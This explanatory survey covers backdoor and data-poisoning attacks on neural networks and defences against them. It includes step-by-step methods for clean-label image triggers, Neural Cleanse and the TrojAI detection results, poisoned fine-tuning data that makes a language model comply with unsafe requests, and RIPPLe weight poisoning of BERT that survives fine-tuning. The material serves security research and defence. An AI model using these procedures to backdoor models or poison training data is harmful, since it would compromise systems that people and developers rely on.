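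The problem also arises in text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". In a clean-label attack, by contrast, every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would accept.

### Why stamping correctly labelled images fails

The obvious approach is to stamp the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, such as by adding a corner pattern to birds labeled "bird". Turner and colleagues tried this with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target. Even when they stamped 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. With wrong labels, about 75 stamped images were enough.

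If a stamped ship is labelled "bird", the network can fit that label only by using the pattern. A stamped bird still looks like a bird, so the network can classify it correctly without the pattern and is less likely to learn it. But stamping all 5,000 birds makes the network rely completely on the pattern, so it no longer recognises unstamped birds.

### Making the birds harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues therefore used two methods to make the poisoned images slightly harder to classify before stamping the pattern on them, so that the pattern became the easiest thing to learn.

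One way uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a short list of numbers (a latent vector) into a realistic image. The attacker

1. searches for the latent vector z₁ whose image is closest to a photograph of a bird,
2. does the same for a photograph from another class, giving z₂,
3. generates an image from a mixture of the two, G((1 − τ) · z₁ + τ · z₂), and
4. stamps the trigger on it and keeps the label "bird".

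With τ = 0.2, the result still looks like a bird, though a blurry one. (The formula in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but its example pictures fit this version.)

The other way uses adversarial examples, which attackers normally show to a finished network. Here they go into the training set. The attacker takes a network that they have trained themselves and looks for the image near the original photograph x on which that network does worst:

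x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the double bars denote distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Turner and colleagues chose ε = 300. A distance of 300 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 5 levels out of 255. The attacker then stamps the altered image and keeps its label.

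With 75 adversarially altered images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the dataset), the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the ten target classes, and clean accuracy didn't visibly change. The GAN images worked less well, and *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, explains why. At test time, the pattern has to outweigh a clear picture of a ship. The GAN images are blurry and contain no strong evidence for any class, so the network can fit them by learning only a weak link between the pattern and the label. The adversarial images contain features of a wrong class, so the network learns to follow the pattern even when other features contradict it.

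Because a black-and-white stamp in the corner of a photograph still looks odd, Turner and colleagues made it fainter, changing each pixel by only 16 levels. They also repeated it in all four corners so that it would survive the random flips and crops that developers often apply during training. This version of the attack needed at least 300 images. As in the sunglasses experiment, the attacker could use a stronger trigger at test time. For every target class where the faint stamp worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength stamp almost always worked.

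Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design and training method and has similar data. When they computed the perturbations with a different kind of network and another dataset, the attack was weaker but still clearly better than stamping alone. A search for outliers can also find the altered images, but ordinary datasets contain many poor-quality images, so a blurry or speckled photo of a bird labeled "bird" is unlikely to raise suspicion.

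### A faint signal across the whole image

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left the natural features unchanged and poisoned a much larger share of the class. Their attacker knows nothing about the network and needs access only to some of the target class's training images.

For handwritten digits, the trigger was a ramp that made the dark background gradually brighter from left to right, by 30 levels in total. A ramp would get lost in the busy background of a road-sign photograph, so for signs they added a faint wave instead:

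v = Δ · sin(2π · j · f / m)

Here v is the change in brightness at column j, m is the number of columns, f = 6 is the number of waves across the picture, and Δ = 20 is their height. Barni and colleagues describe the wave as almost invisible.

Adding the ramp to 30% of the target digit's images gave success rates of 49% to 73% for four target digits. A stronger ramp at test time raised the range to between 87% and 92%. The attack weakened quickly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. For road signs, poisoning 20% of the target class and using the strongest wave at test time gave average success rates of 78% to 93% for four target signs. But those averages cover only the seven classes, out of fifteen, that were easiest to attack, so they overstate the attack's success.

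### Poison Frogs: one test image and no trigger

Both groups still put the trigger into the training images, where someone checking the data might see it. The method for leaving the trigger out came from a different kind of attack. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how to make a network misclassify one test image, which the attacker chooses in advance and never alters. The attack uses no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. It suits an attacker who can't change the input, for instance because a guard watches everyone who walks up to the camera.

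Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. They start with a photograph of a dog, b, and compute

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of values in the network's second-to-last layer. The first term makes the new image resemble the fish inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like the dog to a person. A human labeller calls it a dog, correctly. When the victim retrains the last layer, the layer has to put this image on the dog side of the boundary, and the fish, which has almost the same internal values, usually ends up there too.

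The attacker needs to know the network's weights but not the victim's training data. In an experiment that retrained only the last layer of a public network, one poisoned image caused the intended misclassification in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test image. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this case favoured the attack, because the layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801) and could fit every image. When they retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, one poisoned frog image did not make it misclassify an airplane, because the earlier layers learned to tell the two apart. Fifty poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the test image blended in, succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended this kind of attack to networks trained from scratch.

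### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned this method into a backdoor. Instead of one fixed test image, their poisoned images imitate images with the trigger. Let s be a photograph from the class the attacker wants to disguise, with a small coloured patch pasted on, and let b be an ordinary photograph from the target class. The attacker computes

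z = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(s)‖², with no pixel value more than 16 levels from b

The result looks like b and has the right label, but the network represents it internally much like a photograph with the patch. The attacker uses many photographs and pastes the patch in random places so that the backdoor works on new photographs. The victim does not see the patch until the attacker uses it.

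Saha and colleagues tested ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images among 900 in the target class. The retrained network still classified 98.2% of clean images correctly. On images with the patch, its accuracy fell to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean network. With only two classes, every error is a success for the attacker, so the success rate was about 56%. Poisoning with mislabelled images that had a visible patch was only slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 42.4%.

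The attacker must know which pretrained network the victim will download, and the victim must keep most of it unchanged. In a variant that imitated an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one raised the victim's accuracy on patched images from 50.4% to 64.6%. The attack works best on a single source class. In a 20-class task, it succeeded 69.3% of the time on one chosen class, but 30.7% when the patch had to work on every class.

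### Sleeper Agent: matching gradients

A victim who trains a network from scratch has no fixed internal values for the attacker to imitate. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, imitated the effect on training instead. (A well-known 2024 paper about language models has almost the same title but is unrelated to this attack.)

The gradient of the loss determines which way a training update moves the parameters. The attacker would like the victim to train on dogs with a patch and the label "cat", but those would be easy to spot. So they alter photographs of cats until training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

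A = 1 − cos(angle between the two gradients)

One gradient comes from the altered cats and the other from the patched dogs labelled "cat". A is zero when they point the same way. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a stand-in for the victim's network on clean data.
2. Pick the cat photographs with the largest gradients, since they affect training most.
3. Change their pixels, by at most 16 levels, to reduce A.
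4. Retrain the stand-in on the altered data several times along the way, because the gradients change as a network learns.

Picking the photographs and retraining the stand-in raised the success rate from 34% to 85%.

The attacker needs data from all the classes to train the stand-in, but doesn't need the victim's network. On CIFAR-10, when the stand-in and the victim's network had the same design, the success rate was 24.7% with 50 poisoned images, 49.8% with 100, 72.5% with 250 and 85.3% with 500. These figures are for turning one class into one other, and they varied a lot between pairs of classes. When the victim's network had a different design, poison computed on a single network worked about 30% of the time. Computing it on a mixture of designs other than the victim's raised that to 54%.

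Souri and colleagues also compared their attack with two earlier ones, using 500 images and the same limit of 16 levels. Their attack succeeded 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.1% for Saha and colleagues' attack and 3.7% for Turner and colleagues'. Neither earlier attack was tested under the conditions it was designed for. Saha and colleagues had designed theirs for a known pretrained network, and Souri and colleagues faded Turner and colleagues' stamp to keep it within the limit.

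### Narcissus: a trigger that already resembles the class

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack for someone who has plenty of pictures of one class but may not know what the other classes are, such as a person who contributes their own face to a dataset. The attack requires examples from the target class and some pictures of roughly the same kind from elsewhere, such as faces of strangers.

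Earlier attackers chose an arbitrary trigger and then had to force the network to associate it with the target label. Narcissus computes a trigger that a network already tends to read as the target class. The attacker trains a stand-in network on the outside pictures, briefly continues training it on the target class, and then finds one faint pattern δ that makes it as confident as possible about that class:

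δ = the pattern that minimises the sum of L(x + δ, t) over the target-class images x

No value in the pattern δ may exceed 16 levels. The attacker adds δ to a few target-class images and, at test time, adds it at three times the strength to any other image.

With 25 poisoned bird images in CIFAR-10, the success rate was 97.36%. The same number of mislabelled images with a BadNets trigger reached 88.12%, and Turner and colleagues' method reached 3.21%. On a dataset of 83 celebrities, poisoning three photographs of Miley Cyrus out of 12,454 images gave a success rate of 99.89%.

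Turner and colleagues found that poisoning 6% of the target class was enough for their attack to work. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same attack needed about 70% to exceed 90% success. The two groups used different networks and perturbation limits, which may explain some of the gap.

A pattern that one network classifies as a bird might fool another without any poisoning, as adversarial examples often do. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean network, but the same figure appears in a second comparison with different triggers. It was therefore probably measured on images with no trigger, so it doesn't show how much of the 97% is due to the poison.

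The pattern is also full of fine speckle, and a detector that looks for speckle caught every poisoned image. Zeng and colleagues then computed a smoother pattern, which reduced detection to 59%. But they tested it with 400 poisoned images rather than 25, and its success rate was 90.30%.

### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

Even Narcissus requires a stand-in network and some computing. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derived a trigger by hand. The attacker needs to know only that the task involves natural photographs, and needs target-class images only to add the trigger to them.

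They reasoned that a network will most easily learn a pattern that stands out from the ways in which photographs naturally differ. They score a pattern δ as

score = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is a table of how much each pixel varies across photographs and how closely each pair of pixels varies together. Take just two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Brightening both by one unit scores about 1.05, because neighbouring pixels often get brighter together. Brightening one and darkening the other scores 20. Yang and colleagues don't measure Σ but assume that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Under that assumption, the best pattern for a whole image makes every pixel differ from its neighbours, which is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide.

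The proof covers only the score, so the attack's success had to be tested. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, each changed by at most 10 levels, the success rate reached 95.72%. None of the 19 defences tested reliably removed the backdoor without considerable damage to the network.

### How much of the class the attacker needs

As with the face recogniser, the poisoned share of the target class matters as well as the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If all classes are the same size, the share of the target class equals the share of the dataset times the number of classes.

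| Attack | Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images | Share of dataset | Share of target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| Sleeper Agent | ImageNet | 1,000 | about 640 | 0.05% | about 50% | 44% |
| Narcissus | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Narcissus | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 86% |
| Checkerboard | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 96% |
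| Checkerboard | 100 ImageNet classes | 100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83% |

On CIFAR-10, the newest attacks need very little poisoned data. In the rows with 100 classes or more, the attackers poisoned between a tenth and a half of the target class, except on the celebrity dataset, where Narcissus needed only three photographs, about 2% of the average person's. Controlling a tenth of a class or more is easy for someone who supplies all the pictures of their own face, but hard for someone who hopes that a developer will collect a few of their bird photographs. The large shares also fit the view in *HalluProbe* (2026) that clean-label backdoors are harder to notice but generally weaker than those with wrong labels.

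A language model's training examples have replies instead of class labels, but attackers can make these look harmless too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned fine-tuning data in which prompts containing the trigger get a harmless reply that only expresses agreement. After about 50 such examples, the trigger made the model comply with unsafe requests.

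## Searching a model for its trigger, and triggers that change with the input

Someone who buys or downloads a finished model usually has no training data, only the model and some correctly labelled test images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed that these can be enough to detect a backdoor, identify its target label and reconstruct something close to its trigger.

One way to search a model for its trigger relies on the trigger being small. To make a network without a backdoor read every handwritten digit as a 7, a defender would have to change much of each image. If the network has a backdoor that responds to a 4 × 4 square, changing 16 pixels is enough for any image. The defender therefore finds, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class, and suspects a backdoor if one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

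### The search and the outlier rule

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m, with values from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

This is the blending formula from the sunglasses experiment, except that every pixel has its own strength. For a class t, the program leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images x,

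L(altered x, t) + λ · |m|

Here L is the loss and |m| is the trigger's size, the sum of the mask's values. A mask that fully covers 16 pixels has size 16. λ sets how much size matters, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The Purdue attackers computed their triggers in much the same way, but they fixed the mask and aimed to activate a single neuron.

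The search produces one size per class. The defender then

1. finds the median size,
2. measures each class's distance from that median and takes the median of those distances (the MAD),
3. divides each class's distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get its anomaly index, and
4. flags any class that is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians work well here because one extreme value hardly changes them.

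Suppose the trigger sizes for the ten digits are 12, 50, 54, 57, 60, 62, 65, 68, 71 and 75. (Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger of size 12 from a backdoored digit network; the other nine numbers are invented.) The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 7. The class with size 12 has an index of 49 / (1.4826 × 7) = 4.7, so the defender flags it. The next smallest, with size 50, has an index of 1.1. If the backdoor's trigger had been size 45, its index would have been 1.5 and the defender would have missed it.

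### Results on BadNets and the Purdue models

Wang and colleagues used the BadNets method to backdoor four networks, with a small white square as the trigger. They also tested two face recognisers that the Purdue group had backdoored and published. All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were below 2. The last three columns of the table give attack success rates, in percent, with the attacker's real trigger.

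| Network | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Before repair | After unlearning | After retraining on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | 16 | 12 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
| German traffic signs (BadNets) | 16 | 15 | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| 1,283 faces (BadNets) | 25 | 23 | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| 65 faces (BadNets) | 576 | 171 | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| 2,622 faces, square (Purdue) | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
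| 2,622 faces, watermark (Purdue) | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper takes an index above 3 to mean a probability of more than 99.7% that the network is infected. That figure is too high because it would apply to one class chosen in advance, whereas the defender picks the class with the smallest trigger. If the trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag about one in five clean ten-class networks. In practice, the rule flagged none of the clean networks, but only a handful were tested. In the backdoored network with 1,283 faces, it flagged 23 people who were not targets along with the real target.

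In the BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the real one. In the Purdue networks it appeared somewhere else and looked different, because the search had found another pattern that sets off the same backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern as at least ten times smaller than the original trigger. That is true for the square, but for the watermark the ratio is about six.

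This difference affects repairs that remove the neurons responding most to the recovered trigger. When Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons in one layer of the Purdue square network, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repaired network only with the recovered trigger would have wrongly thought it was nearly safe.

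The other repair, unlearning, worked on all six. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method for finding a backdoor, it needs training data. They generally took a tenth of the original training images, put the recovered trigger on a fifth of those, kept the correct labels and trained for one more round. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the BadNets backdoors but removed most of the Purdue ones. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Purdue attack depends on a few specific neurons, which a little retraining easily disturbs, while BadNets spreads the backdoor over all the layers.

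### Where the search fails

A larger trigger is harder to distinguish from the change needed to push inputs into a clean class. On the traffic signs, detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. With 1,283 faces to tell apart, the method still found triggers that covered 39% of the picture, because pushing inputs into a clean class takes a large change when there are so many classes.

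An attacker can also defeat the outlier rule by planting many backdoors. The rule stopped working once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, because small triggers were no longer unusual. The search still recovered every trigger, so someone who looked at the patterns could have recognised them.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. The trigger in the original BadNets attack on stop signs didn't have to, because the attack aimed to turn one class into one other. To find such a backdoor, the defender must search every pair of classes, which for 43 traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on one pair of digits. Even the ordinary search, which runs once per class, took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor for the 1,283 classes of faces, though stopping early on unpromising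 classes reduced that to 1.3 hours.

### Poisoned examples inside the network

A developer who trained the model can also search the training set, which still contains the poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for these examples in the activations of a late layer rather than in the pixels. Training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, so planes stamped with the trigger and labelled "bird" produce activations that are separate from those of real birds.

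For each class, the defender subtracts the average activations from those of every example and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example then gets the score

score = ((activations − average) · v)²

The defender discards the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and retrains the network from scratch. Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups if

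(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 11σ apart when ε = 5% and about 24σ apart when ε = 1%, so the condition is harder to meet when there is less poison.

Tran and colleagues tested the method by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most runs, it removed all or nearly all of the mislabelled images. In the worst case, where the trigger was a single grey pixel, 57 of 250 remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. The retrained network classified 2.0% of the triggered planes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process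 computer code.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same observation but splits each class into two groups of examples with similar activations. The clustering program always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to judge them. The most reliable method was to retrain the network without one group and then use the new network to classify that group. The new network gives clean examples their existing label, but it classifies most poisoned stop signs as stop signs, despite the label the attacker gave them. On poisoned digits, clustering by activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering by raw pixels. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews.

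In those tests, however, at least a tenth of the target class was poisoned. The Checkerboard attack needs only 20 of a class's 5,000 images, so splitting the class in two would probably follow some natural difference among the other 4,980. Poisoned and clean images also don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). Correctly labelled poison is hard to find too. When Saha and colleagues ran spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger images, the method found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though they specified which class to search.

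### Idle neurons and blended inputs

Gu and colleagues had suggested inspecting the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images. In 2018, three of the BadNets researchers developed the idea into a repair method called Fine-Pruning. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to fall, and then retrains on clean data. The defender doesn't have to search for a trigger, but the method doesn't reveal whether the network had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign network.

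STRIP, from 2019, checks each input while the model is in use. The defender blends the input with clean images from various classes and looks at the predictions. If the input is an ordinary photograph of a dog, blending it with images of a ship, a frog and a truck makes the prediction change. If the photograph contains a strong trigger, the network keeps giving the target label. The defender measures this with entropy, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest (3.3 bits for ten classes) when it spreads the probability evenly. The defender flags inputs with unusually low entropy as suspicious.

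Both STRIP and Neural Cleanse depend on the trigger working no matter what else is in the picture. Two researchers at VinAI Research in Hanoi then built backdoors whose triggers lack this property.

### A different trigger for every image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network, the generator g, alongside the classifier. It takes an image and produces a pattern for that image alone. During training, each image gets one of three treatments:

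- With a probability of 10%, the image gets its own pattern and the target label.
- With a probability of 10%, it gets a pattern made for a different image, and keeps its correct label.
- Otherwise it stays unchanged.

The second treatment, which they call the cross-trigger test, teaches the classifier to ignore a pattern on the wrong image. The generator could still defeat the purpose by producing the same pattern every time, so they add a loss term that grows when two different images x and x′ get similar patterns:

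diversity loss = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The attack needs both the cross-trigger treatment and the diversity loss. Without the cross-trigger treatment, any pattern worked on any image, and Neural Cleanse easily flagged the network, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Without the diversity loss, the generator settled on one pattern, so the classifier had to give the same stamped image two different labels. It learned nothing, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

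With both in place, the anomaly index stayed below 2, because no single small pattern works on every image. STRIP failed because a blended image no longer matches its trigger pattern. Pruning idle neurons never removed the backdoor without ruining clean accuracy. A slight blur, which had weakened the Purdue attack, left this one's success rate at 99.6% on CIFAR-10 but cut clean accuracy from 94.7% to 69.3%.

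This method is inconvenient for the attacker, who must control the training and run the generator on each image they want misclassified. Running the generator is easy with an uploaded file but hard with a face in front of a camera. Nguyen and Tran also admit that their patterns look unnatural.

### Bending the image slightly

Their next attack adds nothing to the image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a slight distortion as the trigger, like a reflection in an uneven mirror, on the grounds that people are bad at noticing small changes of shape and networks are good at it. The attacker makes the distortion once:

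1. Lay a grid of 4 × 4 control points over the image.
2. Give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift, scaled so that the average shift is 0.5. By the paper's formula, that is about half a pixel.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Trim any shift that would reach outside the image.

The attacker then applies the same distortion to every image. The first version simply trained the network on distorted images with the target label. The backdoor worked, but Neural Cleanse found it because the network had learned to recognise tiny pixel-level traces left by the distortion, which a few scattered dots could imitate. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode". 10% of the images get the exact distortion and the target label, and another 20% get a randomly altered version of the distortion and keep their correct label. The network can then no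 longer rely on the traces and has to learn the particular distortion.

The table compares the two attacks, in percent. A "wrong trigger" is a pattern made for another image or a randomly disturbed distortion.

| Attack | Data | Clean images, correct | With trigger, target label | With wrong trigger, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | Digits | 99.5 | 99.5 | 95.3 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 99.3 | 88.2 |
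| Input-aware | Traffic signs | 99.3 | 99.8 | 96.8 |
| WaNet | Digits | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 93.6 |
| WaNet | Traffic signs | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

WaNet got past Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and STRIP. On CIFAR-10, the spectral-signature scores of 1,172 distorted images overlapped completely with those of 5,000 clean ones.

People did better than the detectors. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 volunteers and asked them which traffic signs in a set of 50 were genuine. The volunteers accepted 38.6% of the distorted signs as genuine, compared with at most 8.7% of the images from four earlier kinds of attack. Guessing would have given 50%, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is an overstatement. However, these volunteers knew what to look for and still rejected 17.4% of the genuine signs.

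Nguyen and Tran also used a phone to photograph the images on a screen, and the backdoor worked on 48 of 50. It can therefore survive a poor copy of an image the attacker has already distorted, but the test doesn't show that anyone could trigger it with a physical object. Bending a real stop sign by just the right amount seems difficult.

Other attackers train directly against a known detector, by adding a penalty to the loss whenever that detector would raise an alarm.

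### The TrojAI programme

Most of these detectors were tested on a few networks that their own inventors had backdoored. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a larger and more independent test, the TrojAI programme. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

The organisers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. They began with image classifiers and later added object detectors, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. In the early rounds, they pasted artificial traffic signs onto street scenes and used coloured polygons as triggers. Later triggers worked only in one colour, in one part of the picture or on one class. Some were colour filters over the whole image, which the organisers chose because most trigger searches assume a compact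 patch.

Research teams got some models to practise on, but the models used for scoring stayed on computers at NIST. Each team submitted a program, which ran there without internet access and returned a probability p that each model had a backdoor. The first main measure was cross-entropy, which for a clean model gives a penalty of −ln(1 − p). The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9, 6.9 when p is 0.999, and infinite when p is 1. Teams spent a lot of effort making their probabilities less extreme instead of finding backdoors, so the organisers switched to the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a program gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

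One of the two approaches that stood out was weight analysis, in which a team computes statistics from a model's weights and trains a separate classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, without running the model on any input. This is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had many similar ones for comparison. It did much worse on large models, where a backdoor changes too small a share of the weights to be noticeable. It also worked better when the organisers had fine-tuned all the models from one public original, because a team could then examine what fine-tuning had changed.

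Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse introduced, takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew. It did better on models trained from scratch, which have no common original to compare them with.

Results could vary a lot with how the attacker chose the trigger. When the organisers tried an existing gradient-based detector on backdoored classifiers of Android apps, it scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

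False alarms were a persistent problem because a model can learn a shortcut from unpoisoned data, such as that grass means a cow, and a search will find it just as it finds a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found the same kind of weakness in models that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering couldn't distinguish sets of images that exploited those weaknesses from clean sets. A natural trojan may still be worth fixing, but it isn't evidence that the model's supplier was dishonest.

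### What carried over to language models

The idea of searching for a trigger carried over to text, but researchers had to redo much of the work for each new kind of model. A program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually, but it must replace a word outright, and the number of possible phrases is enormous.

The first round with large language models was easier than the organisers had intended. They had trained the models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response. The phrase appeared so often in training that a model would complete it when given only the first word, which revealed the trigger. For a later round, they kept fixed trigger phrases but varied the response. The backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then shifted to advertising an invented product, sometimes one that wasn't in its training examples.

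Only 194 of the 19,264 models came from the rounds for large language models, so the programme tested detection far less thoroughly there than on images. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models, where the trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase.

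Repair was no easier. The organisers scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it removed by the share of the model's score that it kept on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For example, a repair that cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 36% and kept 87% of the MMLU score would score 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52. The best score that the final report shows for language models was also 0.52, and an entry under the name of the organisers' example program scored 0.45.

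## Backdoors in downloaded models that survive fine-tuning

Many people who download a language model retrain it for their own task, which can remove a backdoor by accident. Clean training data doesn't reinforce the attacker's behaviour, so retraining tends to overwrite it. The backdoor in the American traffic-sign network survived retraining on Swedish signs, but only because the user left the convolutional layers unchanged. People who fine-tune language models often update every weight.

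Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether an attacker could prepare a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Their attacker publishes pretrained weights, perhaps as a copy of a well-known model or as a version specialised for some field. The victim downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, for example to filter spam. The attacker knows the victim's kind of task but not the training settings, and may not have the victim's data.

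### Training that anticipates the user's training

Let θ be the weights that the attacker publishes and FT(θ) the weights after the victim has fine-tuned them. The poisoning loss L_P is low when the model gives triggered texts the target label. The attacker wants

the θ that minimises L_P(FT(θ))

To evaluate a single candidate for θ exactly, the attacker would have to run the whole fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues considered only its first step. If L_FT is the victim's loss and η the step size, that step changes the poisoning loss by approximately

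−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

∇ denotes a gradient, and the dot between the two gradients means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If a model has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 1) and ∇L_FT = (−2, 1), the product is −6 + 1 = −5. With η = 0.01, the victim's step then raises the poisoning loss by 0.05 and weakens the backdoor. If ∇L_FT were (2, −1), the product would be 5 and the same step would strengthen the backdoor.

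The attacker therefore trains the model to minimise

L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term is a penalty that applies only when the two gradients conflict, and λ sets its weight. An attacker without the victim's data computes L_FT on a public dataset for a similar task. Kurita and colleagues call this method RIPPLe. The penalty accounts for only one step of fine-tuning, and real fine-tuning takes many, so only an experiment could show whether it was enough to preserve the backdoor.

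### A new meaning for a rare word

Language models have an embedding for each word or word fragment. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that hardly ever occurs in the victim's data, which is also why rare trigger phrases lasted longer in the jointly trained word predictor. Kurita and colleagues used letter pairs such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers, and gave them new embeddings before starting RIPPLe:

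1. Train a simple classifier on word counts to find ten words that strongly suggest the target label, favouring common words. For positive reviews, these would be words like "great" and "amazing".
2. Fine-tune a separate, clean model on the task and average its embeddings for the ten words.
3. Replace the embedding of each trigger with that average.

The model then treats "cf" like a typical word of praise. Kurita and colleagues call this embedding surgery. Replacing the embeddings before RIPPLe worked much better than replacing them after.

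### Reviews, insults and spam

The victim fine-tuned all the weights of BERT, a widely used language model from Google. Kurita and colleagues tried to make the fine-tuned model classify negative film reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless and spam as legitimate email. They inserted one trigger word into each review and three into each post. For comparison, they trained a model on poisoned data without trying to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning. This baseline is labelled "plain poisoning" in the table.

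The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning, in percent. In the last two columns, the victim used smaller batches and a learning rate two and a half times as high.

| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe and surgery | Plain, higher rate | RIPPLe and surgery, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Same as victim's | 100 | 100 | 39.5 | 63.1 |
| Film reviews | IMDb reviews | 14.5 | 100 | 10.3 | 52.8 |
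| Film reviews | Yelp reviews | 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Film reviews | Amazon reviews | 100 | 100 | 14.7 | 55.8 |
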